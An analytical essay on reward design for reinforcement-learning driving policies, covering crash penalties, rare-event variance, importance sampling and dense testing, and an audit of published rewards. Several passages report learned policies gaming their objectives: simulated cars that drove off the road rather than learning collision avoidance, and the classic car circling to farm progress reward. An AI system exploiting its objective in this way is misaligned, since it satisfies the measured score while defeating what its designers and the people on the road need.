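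*Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) proposes using expected values to decide how much risk an automated car should take. In one of its examples, the car is behind a truck that has stopped at a green light because it has broken down or is making a delivery. Moving into the left lane would give the car a better view of the signal and of what the truck is doing, but it carries a small risk of a crash. Under this approach, the car should change lanes if the expected benefit is greater than the expected cost. Comparing the two requires someone to put money and human life on the same scale.

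Transport economists already do that with the value of a statistical life, a sum of money representing the benefit of reducing the risk of death. *Demand Modeling for Advanced Air Mobility* (2024), which compares air taxis with ground transport, multiplies this value by a trip's risk and adds the result to the trip's cost. Leurent mentions that speed limits and pandemic lockdowns also depend on how much a society will give up to save a life.

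Suppose a government values a death avoided at 10 million dollars and an hour of travel at 20 dollars. A merge that saves ten seconds is then worth about 5.6 cents, and avoiding one death is worth as much as about 180 million such merges. Even if only one crash in a thousand were fatal, the crash penalty would have to be at least 180,000 times the reward for a completed merge, roughly 200 times the threshold in the worked example. With that penalty, the reckless policy scores worse than never attempting the manoeuvre.

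Expected utility also has a theoretical defence. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that if someone's preferences between gambles satisfy four conditions, every outcome can be given a number such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average. The most relevant condition here is continuity, which requires that however bad an outcome is, a small enough chance of it is worth accepting for some gain. Someone who would refuse any chance of a crash, whatever the benefit, violates this condition and would never drive. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, 2022) sets out the conditions under which maximising expected total reward can capture a goal, but does not claim that every goal meets them.

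This is a good defence of averaging but a much weaker defence of the naive recipe. The theorem shows that suitable numbers exist, but it doesn't show that an engineer's penalty of 10 is one of them. It also assigns a number to each outcome, whereas a fixed crash penalty treats a scraped bumper and a fatal collision as equally bad. The roundabout example and the threshold of 909 are therefore evidence against particular penalties, not against using an average.

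### Why one number may not be enough

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, define safety as satisfying a set of constraints rather than minimising total risk. Reducing risk far enough is normally one of these constraints, but others limit who bears the risk and which rules the car may break.

In one of Koopman and Widen's hypothetical cases, automated driving halves the total number of road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed. If 15 of every 100 deaths had been pedestrians, 30 of every 50 would be afterwards. This is an improvement if only total deaths count, but Koopman and Widen expect some of the people affected to find it unacceptable. A defender of expected utility could penalise pedestrian deaths more heavily, but the objection is to a pattern across a whole fleet. A reward that scores one car's episode at a time contains no information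 about that pattern, so someone would have to keep adjusting the penalty from outside.

Koopman and Widen's other case starts from a real recall of a driving system that rolled through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. They suppose a study found that this reduced rear-end collisions and made the roads safer overall. They think the system would still seem unreasonably risky because it automated a violation of traffic law, and its maker could be liable for negligence if the car hit a pedestrian it hadn't detected. A penalty for rolling through stop signs would reduce the behaviour, but the car would still do it whenever the expected benefit was greater than the penalty.

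Waiting can also harm people. The San Francisco fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work, and a car can sometimes cause such interference by stopping to avoid a crash. The merge-or-wait table gives waiting a reward of 0 in every situation, which is reasonable at a quiet roundabout but wrong when an ambulance is behind the car.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a single reward can represent a set of goals only if any two outcomes can be compared and measured on a common scale. People who accept putting a value on delay and vehicle damage may not accept putting one on shifting deaths from drivers to pedestrians.

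A penalty for crashes and a limit on them work differently when traffic changes. At a penalty of 1,000, the cautious policy in the worked example narrowly wins. If heavier traffic cuts its completion rate to 80% and nothing else changes, the penalty needed to favour it rises to about 1,919. A penalty of 1,000 then favours the reckless policy, which has a hundred times as many crashes. A limit of one crash per 100,000 manoeuvres would rule out the reckless policy in both cases.

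Such a limit still relies on an average, because a crash probability is the expected value of a quantity that is 1 when the car crashes and 0 when it doesn't. But it does not add crashes and completed manoeuvres into one total. Somebody also has to choose the limit, and once a car meets it, the limit does nothing to make crashes rarer, even where avoiding them would not reduce the reward. So it makes sense to keep a realistic crash penalty in the reward as well.

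## Why rare crashes are hard to learn from

Even if an engineer sets the right crash penalty, the training program only learns from it when a car crashes, and a good policy almost never crashes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think naive reinforcement learning fails for this reason, however carefully someone tunes it. They say the solution must come from the design of the system, not from "numerical conditioning tricks".

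### The noise from a single crash

Because a policy-gradient method scales each update by the return $G$ of a whole episode, any noise in $G$ goes straight into the update. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate how much of it comes from crashes in their overtaking example, where a crash has probability $p$ and earns $-r$, and every other episode earns between −1 and 1. The variance of the return is the average of its square minus the square of its average. Crashes alone add $pr^2$ to the average square, and the average return is at most $pr+(1-p)$ away from zero, so

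$$\operatorname{Var}(G)\ge pr^2-\bigl(pr+(1-p)\bigr)^2\approx pr^2$$

The approximation holds when $p$ is small and $r$ is at least $1/p$. A penalty of roughly $1/p$ is needed when the car must either take the risk or give up the manoeuvre.

With $p=0.0001$ and $r=10{,}000$, the variance is about 10,000 and the standard deviation about 100. The standard error of an average over $N$ episodes is then $100/\sqrt{N}$, so reducing it to 0.01 takes 100 million episodes. Comparing policies can require this much precision. At a penalty of 1,000, the reckless and cautious policies compared earlier differed by only 0.009 in expected return.

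Training changes the policy long before 100 million episodes have run. If it does so after every batch of 1,000 episodes, about 90% of batches contain no crash. The update then reinforces whatever earned the most reward, which might be forcing the car into small gaps. Most of the remaining batches contain one crash, which lowers the batch's average return by about 10. The update gives the crash episode, including any sensible braking in it, at least 10,000 times the weight of an ordinary one.

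The root of the problem is how few crashes occur in training, not the size of the penalty. The relative error in a crash rate estimated from $k$ crashes is about $1/\sqrt{k}$, so getting within 1% takes about 10,000 crashes, which is how many the 100 million episodes would contain. Dividing every reward by 10,000 would cut the standard deviation to 0.01, but it would shrink the differences between policies by the same factor.

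A large crash penalty also makes the rest of the reward harder to measure. Estimating the average reward from ordinary driving to within 0.09 takes at most about 120 episodes if the program tracks that reward separately, and about 1.2 million if it receives only the total. Counting crashes separately would solve this problem, but it wouldn't make crashes any easier to find.

According to Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, subtracting a baseline only moves the problem to estimating the baseline, which the program must do from the same noisy returns. In the example, crashes lower the true average by 1. A batch of 1,000 episodes with no crash therefore gives a baseline that is too high by about 1, and a batch with one crash gives a baseline that is too low by about 9. Even a perfectly accurate constant baseline would barely help, because it shifts every return by the same amount and leaves the crash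 about 10,000 below everything else.

### The wait for the first crash

If each episode has probability $p$ of ending in a crash, the first crash takes $1/p$ episodes on average. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues infer that any algorithm that learns from expected return needs at least that many episodes. At one crash per billion episodes of 25 seconds each, that is nearly 800 years of driving.

Simulated driving is much faster. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) ran about a billion steps, each a tenth of a second long, in a day on a single graphics processor. A billion episodes of 250 steps, containing one crash on average, would therefore take 250 processor-days. A large company could easily afford that, but estimating the crash rate to within 1% requires 10,000 crashes, which would take 2.5 million processor-days to collect.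 Even an estimate to within 10% would take 25,000 processor-days.

The bound is also less general than Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues claim. An untrained policy crashes constantly, so the program has plenty of crashes to learn from at first, and they become scarce only as the policy approaches the target rate. Liu and Feng (2024) also observe, in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, that as a system gets safer it produces fewer of the events it needs to improve.

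People also learn to drive without crashing thousands of times. Liu and Feng put the typical training at less than a hundred hours. Learner drivers already know how heavy objects move and what happens when they collide, so they can recognise a dangerous gap without having hit anything. The $1/p$ bound applies to a program that has no such knowledge, gets no sign of danger until it crashes, and encounters danger only as often as it occurs in ordinary traffic.

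### What a record without crashes proves

Cornelisse and colleagues cite a rate of one police-reported crash per 800,000 kilometres for human drivers in the United States, and one crash per 24,800 kilometres in San Francisco. The San Francisco rate is about 32 times higher. City driving is harder, but the difference may also reflect which crashes each study counted.

The rarity of crashes makes a car hard to test as well as hard to train. The chance of completing $N$ independent episodes without a crash is

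$$(1-p)^N\approx e^{-pN}$$

If the crash rate per episode, $p$, were greater than $3/N$, the chance of seeing no crash in $N$ episodes would be below 5%, since $e^{-3}\approx 0.05$. A tester who sees no crash in $N$ episodes can therefore say with 95% confidence that the crash rate is at most about $3/N$. The table applies this rule to episodes of 400 metres, the length of the double merge.

| Crash rate | Kilometres per crash | Episodes per crash | Crash-free kilometres needed to show the car is no worse |
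|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example, $p=0.0001$ | 4,000 | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| San Francisco drivers | 24,800 | 62,000 | 74,400 |
| US drivers, police-reported | 800,000 | 2 million | 2.4 million |
| One crash in a billion episodes | 400 million | 1 billion | 1.2 billion |

The car in the worked example crashes once in 10,000 episodes, which is about 200 times as often per kilometre as the average US driver. A car as safe as that driver would have even fewer crashes to learn from. The comparison is rough because a merge is more dangerous than an average stretch of road.

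If the car has one crash during the test, the multiplier rises from 3 to about 4.7, and showing that the car matches the US rate takes nearly 3.8 million kilometres. Deaths are even rarer, at about one per 100 million miles for human drivers according to Liu and Feng's 2022 preprint of *Curse of rarity*, so a car would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse.

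A benchmark of 10,000 simulated scenarios is small by comparison. If the test covers one car in each scenario, a perfect score shows only that the car crashes in fewer than about 3 scenarios in 10,000. At nine seconds each, the scenarios add up to 25 hours of driving, or 1,250 kilometres at 50 kilometres per hour. A perfect score is therefore consistent with a crash about every 420 kilometres.

The rule also assumes that the test conditions match the road and nobody changes the software. In University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026), Henry Liu describes a "seesaw problem", in which retraining a network to fix one fault leads to another later. Strictly speaking, each new version would need its own test.

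### Making danger more frequent

The $pr^2$ calculation applies to one fixed policy in traffic where dangerous situations occur at their natural frequency. Engineers control the simulator, so they can make these situations more common.

Suppose the car crashes only after another vehicle cuts in very close. This happens in one episode in 100, and the car crashes in one in 100 of those episodes, so the overall crash probability is still 0.0001. If the simulator puts a close cut-in into every episode, the car crashes in one episode in 100. Close cut-ins are then 100 times more common than in ordinary traffic, so the program can recover the correct average for ordinary traffic by giving each of these crashes a weight of 1/100.

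| | Ordinary traffic | A close cut-in every time, reweighted |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a crash | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Return from a crash, after weighting | −10,000 | −100 |
| Effect of crashes on the average return | −1 | −1 |
| Standard deviation | about 100 | about 10 |
| Episodes for a standard error of 0.01 | 100 million | about 1 million |

This technique is *importance sampling*. It gives the same answer on average as ordinary traffic, from a hundredth as many episodes. (The program would also need some ordinary episodes to measure the rest of the reward, but these are cheap.)

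The difficulty is that real traffic involves many vehicles making many decisions. The weight of an episode is then a product of ratios, with one factor for each decision by another road user:

$$W=\prod_{k}\frac{P(u_k\mid s_k)}{q(u_k\mid s_k)}$$

Here $P$ is the natural probability of the movement $u_k$ in state $s_k$, and $q$ is its probability in the altered traffic. Small differences between $P$ and $q$ multiply over an episode. If each of 250 steps increased the average squared weight by 5%, it would grow by a factor of about 200,000 over the whole episode, and the weights would be noisier than the crashes they replaced. Liu and Feng report that many such methods can therefore handle only short scenarios with few moving vehicles.

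A simpler option is to leave out the weights. Making danger 100 times more common then has much the same effect as making the crash penalty 100 times larger, without the extra noise of a larger penalty. In the cut-in example, crashes with a penalty of 100 would reduce the average reward as much as crashes with a penalty of 10,000 do in ordinary traffic. But the policy learns to drive in traffic where people constantly cut in, so it may be too timid elsewhere.

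In *Threat-guided Policy-aware Scene Perturbation for Safe Autonomous Driving with Online Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Ou and colleagues (2026) train on altered scenes without weighting them. A second network selects up to eight nearby objects that matter most to the current policy. It can change their speed or when they appear, as well as the car's own starting state. The same policy then drives the original and the altered scene. A threat score for each run combines the time to collision, the distance to other objects and to the road edge, and any collision or departure from the road. The second network learns to make changes that raise this score.

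After 2 million simulated miles, their policy avoided collisions as well as ordinary PPO did after 4 million. This is a useful reduction, but far smaller than the factor of 100 in the cut-in example. One likely reason is that real scenes have no label identifying the one situation that leads to crashes.

### Dense reinforcement learning

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) addresses the problem of multiplying weights. Its method trains the traffic around a self-driving car to expose the car's weaknesses, without changing the car's own policy.

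Most vehicles behave as human drivers do in recorded traffic. At certain moments, a network sets the probability that the most threatening vehicle will make a hostile manoeuvre, such as cutting in. Every other movement keeps its natural probability, so nearly all the factors in the weight are 1 and their product remains manageable.

Useful examples are also rare in this network's training data, because most of what the surrounding traffic does doesn't affect whether the car crashes. Feng and colleagues deal with this by editing the data, which is the "dense" part of their method. At each moment, they calculate an upper estimate of the chance of a crash within a short period, such as the next second. They discard the moments that aren't critical and join the rest together, so that the reward at the end of an episode passes back only through critical moments.

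One test of the editing used a simpler task, where the only goal was to cause crashes. PPO controlled the eight vehicles nearest the car on a three-lane motorway and earned 20 points whenever the car crashed. It made no progress when trained on all the data, but learned to cause crashes when trained on only the critical moments, even though this meant discarding 80.5% of the episodes completely and 99.3% of all steps.

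For the main experiments, Feng and colleagues counted how many tests it took to estimate a car's crash rate to within 30%.

| Test | Tests needed in ordinary traffic | Tests needed in trained traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 |
| Simulated three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 |
| Real car, motorway test track | 25 million | 156 |
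| Real car, urban test track | 21 million | 117 |

In ordinary traffic, the simulated car crashed 1.58 times per 10 million tests. Estimating that rate to within plus or minus 30% at 90% confidence takes about 30 crashes, or about 190 million tests. In the trained traffic, the same car crashed about once every 310 tests, and after weighting, the estimated crash rates agreed with those from ordinary traffic to within the experiment's precision.

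The real car was a Lincoln saloon that ran open-source driving software on a physical track while responding to simulated traffic. The figures for ordinary traffic here had to be calculated, since nobody could run 25 million tests on a track.

These results largely remove the objection that plain sampling takes too long to measure a crash rate. But the measurement is only as accurate as the model of human driving behind it. If the model gives some dangerous behaviour a probability of zero, that behaviour never appears in the test. The experiments also varied only the road layout and the movement of other vehicles, so they did not test the effects of rain or fog.

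### From testing the car to training it

Liu and Feng's "curse of rarity" is the broader claim that when important events are rare, most data contain almost no information about them. They support it with a theorem about gradients. Let $P(B)$ be the share of samples that are critical, and compare an estimate of the gradient from all the data with one that sets every uncritical sample to zero. Under two conditions, both are right on average, but

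$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{all data})\ge\frac{1}{P(B)}\operatorname{Var}(\text{critical data only})$$

If one sample in a million is critical, ignoring the rest cuts the variance by a factor of at least a million. This minimum factor is one divided by the frequency of critical events. Liu and Feng describe it as growing exponentially with rarity because they define rarity on a logarithmic scale.

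The first condition is that uncritical samples contribute nothing to the gradient on average. This is plausible for a hostile background vehicle, which can't cause a crash from 200 metres away, but more doubtful for the self-driving car's own choice of manoeuvre. If the car pulls in behind a lorry and ten seconds later has nowhere to go, the decision to pull in was the mistake. An estimate covering only the next second would classify that decision as safe, and the sample would be discarded. Liu and Feng accept that the definition of a critical event has to change with the task.

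The second condition is that uncritical samples produce gradients as large, on average, as critical ones. Liu and Feng expect this to be roughly true at the start of training, when the network's weights are random. This is far from true in the setting of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues. A crash there has a squared return of 100 million, compared with at most 1 for any other episode, so nearly all the variance comes from crashes, and discarding uneventful episodes would remove about one ten-thousandth of it.

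Filtering also doesn't produce crashes. The program still has to simulate about $1/p$ ordinary episodes to find one, unless it makes dangerous situations more frequent or learns from something more common than a crash.

Liu and Feng argue in their preprint that a car needs to train on near misses, dangerous situations that it escaped, as well as on crashes. According to the Michigan account, near misses are about a thousand times as common as crashes in simulated testing. A car that crashes once in 10,000 episodes would therefore have a near miss about once in ten. Estimating its near-miss rate to within 10% would take about 1,000 episodes, compared with about a million for its crash rate.

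A continuous safety measure provides information even about drives without a near miss. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) uses the shortest time to collision in a simulated drive and estimates how often it falls below a safety threshold. This measure distinguishes a drive with a minimum of 1.2 seconds from one with a minimum of 6 seconds, even if neither ended in a crash.

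Near misses and crashes can have different causes, so a policy might halve its near misses by leaving larger gaps on the motorway and still hit cyclists just as often at junctions.

A Michigan-led team has trained the car itself on both crashes and near misses, and reports a 90% improvement in safety performance in tests at the university's Mcity track. This is the most direct evidence that denser data can improve the driving policy as well as the test. The size of the benefit is unclear because the university's account doesn't define safety performance or give the crash rate before and after. If safety performance means crash rate, a 90% improvement would turn one crash in 10,000 episodes into one in 100,000, still about 20 times the US human rate on the rough conversion above.

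### What a learned value function adds

An actor-critic method can reduce the noise without changing the traffic. In the cut-in example, an ideal value function would lower the expected return by 100 as soon as another vehicle cut in close, because a 1% chance of losing 10,000 is an expected loss of 100. The policy would then receive a signal of −100 in one episode in 100 instead of −10,000 in one episode in 10,000. The standard deviation would fall from 100 to 10, as it does with importance sampling.

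Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that replacing the return with an expected return of this kind keeps the gradient correct on average. This holds without the Markov assumption, as long as the expectation takes into account everything that has happened so far in the episode.

The program still has to learn that a close cut-in has a 1% chance of ending in a crash. Estimating that chance to within 10% of its true value takes about 100 crashes, or a million ordinary episodes, so some of the difficulty now lies in learning the value function, as it did with the baseline. Unlike a constant baseline, though, a neural network value function can apply what it learns from one cut-in to similar ones. It can also start learning early in training, when the policy still crashes often. Those early estimates need correcting as the policy improves, because the chance of a crash depends on how the car responds.

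The variance calculation rules out much less than Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest. High variance is a serious obstacle for a program that relies on raw returns from ordinary traffic, but an actor-critic method in a simulator full of close cut-ins avoids much of it. However, errors in the value function then affect what the policy learns. If the value function puts the chance of a crash in a close cut-in at 0.1% when it is really 1%, the policy will treat close cut-ins as ten times safer than they are, and the program may need many more crashes to correct the mistake.

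## How published reward functions value a crash

The right crash penalty could be anything from about 1 to more than a billion, depending on how much reward the car gains by taking a risk. Researchers have mostly chosen penalties between 1 and 100. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, a 2021 audit by Bradley Knox and four colleagues, examines what such choices imply. It covers 19 papers from 2017 to 2020.

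Knox and colleagues collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. Thirteen were all they could find at leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and the other six came from respected venues that focus on automated driving. They picked ten for closer study. Only one of these fully stated its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode, so they wrote to the researchers for missing details.

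### Crashing halfway or staying parked

One of their tests compares a trip in which the car drives faultlessly until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it stays parked. Anyone affected would presumably prefer the parked car. Nine of the ten reward functions could be tested this way, since a collision seemed to be impossible in the tenth paper's task. Seven of those nine gave the higher return to the trip that ended in a crash.

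The table shows Knox and colleagues' estimates for five of the nine.

| Driving task | Staying parked | Crashing halfway | Completing the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated town, 1 km | 0 | 501 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout, 125 m | −50 | 601.5 | 1,225 |
| Choosing manoeuvres in a town, 1 km | −3,711 | 175 | 550 |
| Junction, 20 m | −1 | −10.1 | 0.8 |
| Crowded streets, 40 m | −120 | about −2,342 | −31 |

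The reward in the top row came with CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and gave the car 1 point per metre of progress. By Knox and colleagues' reading, it deducted 0.00002 points for the worst possible collision damage, the same amount the car earned by moving a fiftieth of a millimetre. It deducted another 2 points if the car ended up in the wrong lane. The reward in the third row has a different fault. It deducts points for every second below the desired speed, so a car that stays parked until time runs out loses thousands.

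Knox and colleagues added up the rewards without discounting, although nearly all the papers used discounting in training. With a discount factor of 0.99 every tenth of a second, the CARLA reward still favours the trip that ends in a crash, which earns about 160 points, over staying parked, which earns 0.

A reward that fails this test can still favour careful driving over careless driving, because the car loses future reward when it crashes (about 500 points in the simulated town). The test is most informative when the car can't proceed safely and should stay where it is.

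### From a reward to kilometres per crash

The two rewards that passed put a crash below staying parked, but this leaves open how much crash risk they tolerate. To find out, Knox and colleagues look for the success rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return. Let $p$ be the probability that a trip succeeds (elsewhere $p$ is the probability of a crash), and let $G$ be the return from each kind of trip. The break-even point satisfies

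$$G_{\text{parked}}=p\,G_{\text{success}}+(1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

which rearranges to

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{G_{\text{parked}}-G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{success}}-G_{\text{parked}}}$$

The left-hand side is the number of successful trips per crash. The trip that ends in a crash adds another half, so

$$\text{kilometres per crash}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}+0.5\right)\times\text{trip length}$$

At the junction, a crash scores 9.1 points less than staying parked, and a success scores 1.8 more. Driving therefore scores higher than staying parked if the car completes more than about 5.1 successful trips per crash. At 20 metres per trip, the break-even rate is one crash every 110 metres.

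The crowded-street reward is the strictest of the nine. Its penalty grows with the square of the car's speed, and it breaks even at one crash per 1.02 kilometres. (The paper prints a crash return of −515.71 for this reward, apparently by mistake. Its own formula gives about −2,342, which is also the figure that leads to 1.02 kilometres.)

Knox and colleagues estimated how often a drunk 16- or 17-year-old crashes in the United States by multiplying the crash rate for that age group by 37. Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often would count as acceptable. One of the nine was written for a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say it shouldn't be held to the standards of real roads. The human figures also include only crashes reported to the police, while a simulator may count every contact. This makes the comparison somewhat unfair,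 but it probably doesn't account for a 2,000-fold difference.

### A reward from 2025

The same test works on newer rewards. In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) trained a behavioural planner on 1,300 traffic scenarios recorded by Waymo. The car receives 25 points for arriving. It loses 10 for hitting a vehicle, 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and 15 for leaving the road.

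If only arrival (+10) and collisions with vehicles (−25) count, a car that stays parked earns 0. A car that drives also averages 0 when $p/(1-p) = 10/25 = 0.4$, where $p$ is the probability that a trip ends in a crash. It therefore breaks even at two crashes for every five successful trips.

The reward also adds points for speed and progress and deducts points for jerky driving. If the additions outweigh the deduction, the break-even figure is lower. If together they came to more than 10 points over half a trip, a car that hit a vehicle halfway would score higher than one that stayed parked.

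The US average is one police-reported crash per 800,000 kilometres, or about one per 80,000 trips of 10 kilometres. At 25 points a trip, the crash penalty would need to be about 2 million points to match that rate. If the trips were only 100 metres long and still earned 25 points each, the penalty would need to be about 200 million, so a crash penalty is hard to interpret without knowing the length of the trip.

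Li and Okhrin trained on a separate safety cost as well as the reward, calculating it at every decision. The software predicts where nearby road users will be along the car's planned path, which extends up to two seconds ahead. It estimates the probability of hitting each one and multiplies this by the likely harm, which depends on the speeds and masses involved. The cost combines the average risk, how unequally the risk falls on different people, and the worst possible harm. Training aims to keep the total cost over an episode below a limit.

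This gives the car a warning before a crash, and extra reward for speed can't compensate for going over the limit. The table shows the average risk scores in 75 scenarios that weren't used in training.

| Training | Risk to other people | Risk to the car itself |
|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| Safety cost subtracted from the reward | 0.158 | 0.045 |
| Safety cost limited to 0.6 | 0.165 | 0.049 |
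| Safety cost limited to 0.6, with risky moments replayed more often | 0.071 | 0.029 |

Adding the safety cost as an ordinary penalty accounted for nearly three quarters of the fall in risk to other people. The limit on its own did no better than the penalty. The best result also required training the program more often on stored examples of risky moments.

The car trained on the reward alone took the kind of risks its low penalties would suggest. Behind a cyclist on a two-way road with congested oncoming traffic, it tried to overtake with an uncomfortably small gap. In a left turn, it came within 0.4 seconds of a collision. The risk scores come from the same kind of calculation as the training cost. They are not crash rates, so a limit of 0.6 can't be converted into kilometres per crash.

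### Reward shaping

Besides small crash penalties, the audit identified a problem with reward shaping, which is extra reward for behaviour thought to help. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 papers used shaping, considered two more debatable, and found none in the remaining four. Shaping is tempting because a car that receives a reward only on arrival may drive for minutes without any feedback on its driving.

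The reward functions in these papers rewarded overtaking and keeping a distance from other vehicles. They penalised changing lane, straying from the lane centre, steering away from straight ahead and, in one case, having the turn signal on. All these rules have exceptions. For example, a penalty for changing lane discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

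One reward function for city driving deducts up to half a point every tenth of a second, depending on how far the car is from the centre of its planned path. A car that moves over by a metre for four seconds to give a cyclist room loses 10 points, while the explicit penalty for a crash is 1 point. A car trained this way therefore probably avoids crashing mainly because it would lose future reward.

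A penalty for something people care about can also conflict with safety. For example, a penalty on fuel use discourages a burst of acceleration that might avoid a collision. But people do want to save fuel, and if the weights are right, the collision far outweighs the fuel. By contrast, nobody wants a car to stay in the centre of its lane for its own sake, so if it gives up any safety to do so, nothing is gained in return. In the racing game, the researchers noticed that their car missed the best line because it always tried to stay in the centre of the track.

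Some kinds of shaping provably leave the best policy unchanged. The best known is potential-based shaping, in which the designer gives every state a score $\Phi(s)$ and pays the car for changes in that score:

$$F(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$$

Over an episode of $T$ steps, almost all of these payments cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

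If $\Phi$ is zero in every final state, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the car started, so no policy can increase it. For example, if $\Phi$ is minus the distance from the lane centre in metres and there is no discounting, a car that moves over by a metre for the cyclist loses 1 point as it moves out and regains it when it returns, however long it stays out.

Because of the condition on final states, a car that earned a point per metre through potential-based shaping would lose all 500 points if it crashed after 500 metres. Under the CARLA reward, the car keeps the points it earned before the crash.

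Progress towards the destination is arguably an outcome in itself, so rewarding it need not count as shaping. But Knox and colleagues point out that rewarding it in proportion to distance has an odd result: a taxi that always drops its passenger halfway gets the same reward as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest.

Eight of the ten papers studied in detail used reward shaping. Only two of the eight acknowledged it, and none separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether it changed the best policy. Most also judged their cars by measures other than return, so when a car crashed often, it was hard to tell whether training had failed to find a high-return policy or whether such a policy could still crash often.

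Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had chosen their rewards. All eight had adjusted the terms or weights by trial and error until the car drove satisfactorily. Such tuning removes obvious faults, but it fits the reward to one learning algorithm, one simulator and one length of training. The same reward may work badly after a longer training run or in different traffic.

### Cars that found a cheaper way to fail

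A learning program sometimes collects reward in a way its designer didn't intend. The standard example is a car that drives in circles to earn the same progress reward repeatedly. Knox and colleagues saw nothing so blatant in the 19 papers and suspect that trial and error had removed such cases before publication.

In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) trained simulated cars to overtake a slow vehicle and to turn left at junctions without traffic lights. They represented safety as a cost separate from the reward. When they assigned a higher cost to collisions than to lesser violations, the cars learned to drive off the road instead of learning to avoid collisions.

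Completing the manoeuvre safely would have brought an even higher reward, so a perfect optimiser would not have left the road. The cars had learned the easier of the two improvements. Li and colleagues say the problem was particularly severe because they had put realistic limits on acceleration and steering, so avoiding a collision took a series of correct actions. Leaving the road presumably took only one or two.

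The final version of the reward deducts 10 each for a collision, for leaving the road and for driving on the wrong side. This removes the incentive to swap one failure for another, but it also makes running onto an empty verge as bad as hitting a car. The 2025 reward goes further, deducting 15 for leaving the road and only 10 for hitting a vehicle. Under those penalties alone, a car that can no longer stop in time loses fewer points by hitting the vehicle in front than by swerving onto the verge. The separate safety cost counteracts this, at least in part.

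Penalties can also conflict and discourage a manoeuvre that the designer wants. Fu and colleagues ran an ablation of MindDrive, comparing versions of the system with parts removed, and found that the car overtook less when penalties conflicted.

Reward terms can easily conflict. One reward in the 2021 audit gives 0.5 points for overtaking and deducts 0.25 for each lane change. If the car pulls out and then returns to its lane, the two deductions cancel the bonus, and only the points for higher speed still favour overtaking. Comfort terms can also conflict with safety. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) mentions two papers whose rewards penalise hard braking, which is sometimes the only way to avoid a crash.

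### The car that never moves

The usual objection to simply making the crash penalty much larger is that the car would then learn not to drive.

Suppose a car earns the reward of 25 for arriving and 0 for staying parked, and its current policy crashes on a trip with probability $q$. Driving then has a higher expected return than staying parked only if the crash penalty is below $25(1-q)/q$.

| Crash rate of the current policy | Largest penalty at which driving beats staying parked |
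|---|---|
| 1 trip in 2 | 25 |
| 1 trip in 10 | 225 |
| 1 trip in 100 | 2,475 |
| 1 trip in 10,000 | about 250,000 |
| 1 trip in 80,000 | about 2 million |

An untrained car might crash on half its trips. With a crash penalty of 2 million, its expected return from driving is about minus 1 million, so it does better by staying parked. That is the right choice for a car that drives so badly, but a parked car gains no driving experience, so it never gets good enough for driving to be worthwhile.

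Knox and colleagues reply that the true penalty needn't apply from the start. The designer first sets it according to how much risk would be acceptable on a real road. Training begins with a much smaller penalty, which rises to the true value as the car improves. The smaller penalties are then temporary reward shaping, and the final objective is the one the designer wanted. The car can also start with a policy that already drives reasonably well, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues did by training on human driving first.

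This answers the objection in principle, but Knox and colleagues didn't test it. To follow the table, the designer would have to know the car's current crash rate, which gets harder to measure as crashes become rarer. If the penalty rises too quickly, the car stops driving. Even with a perfect schedule, the last stage of training combines a penalty of 2 million with very few crashes, so the noise problem remains.

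Excessive caution also depends on how the program learns. Li and colleagues compared five training methods with the same reward, cost for a crash and limit on total cost. In 2,000 overtaking tests, one method ran out of time in 887 and had 97 collisions. Their own method never ran out of time and had 99 collisions, so the other method's extra caution prevented almost no crashes. They trained each method only once, so some of the difference could be luck.

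Designers often deduct points for every second that passes to get an overly cautious car moving, which can make crashing score higher than waiting. The city-driving reward with the 1-point crash penalty uses a more careful rule that ends the episode when the car stands still for no reason but allows it to wait behind an obstacle or at a red light.

### Rewards since the audit

The review by Abouelazm and colleagues found many of the same faults three years later. Many papers still used a flat collision penalty that ignored severity. Most added the terms for safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules without weighting them, and where researchers did use weights, they often tuned them by hand. None of the reward functions changed with the driving context, such as the weather or the type of road. Several rewarded speed or distance even when the car was heading away from its destination.

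The review also found no general method for validating a reward apart from the checks in the 2021 audit, and it describes some of those as impractical to do by hand. At least seven of the papers it discusses were also in the audit, so it isn't entirely independent evidence. It shows that the old faults were still in the literature in 2024, but it is weaker evidence of how common they were in new work.

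*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) covers about 100 papers that used the CARLA simulator and lists sparse rewards and safety guarantees among the persistent challenges. Sparse rewards are the main reason for reward shaping, so researchers are still tempted to add more hand-written terms.

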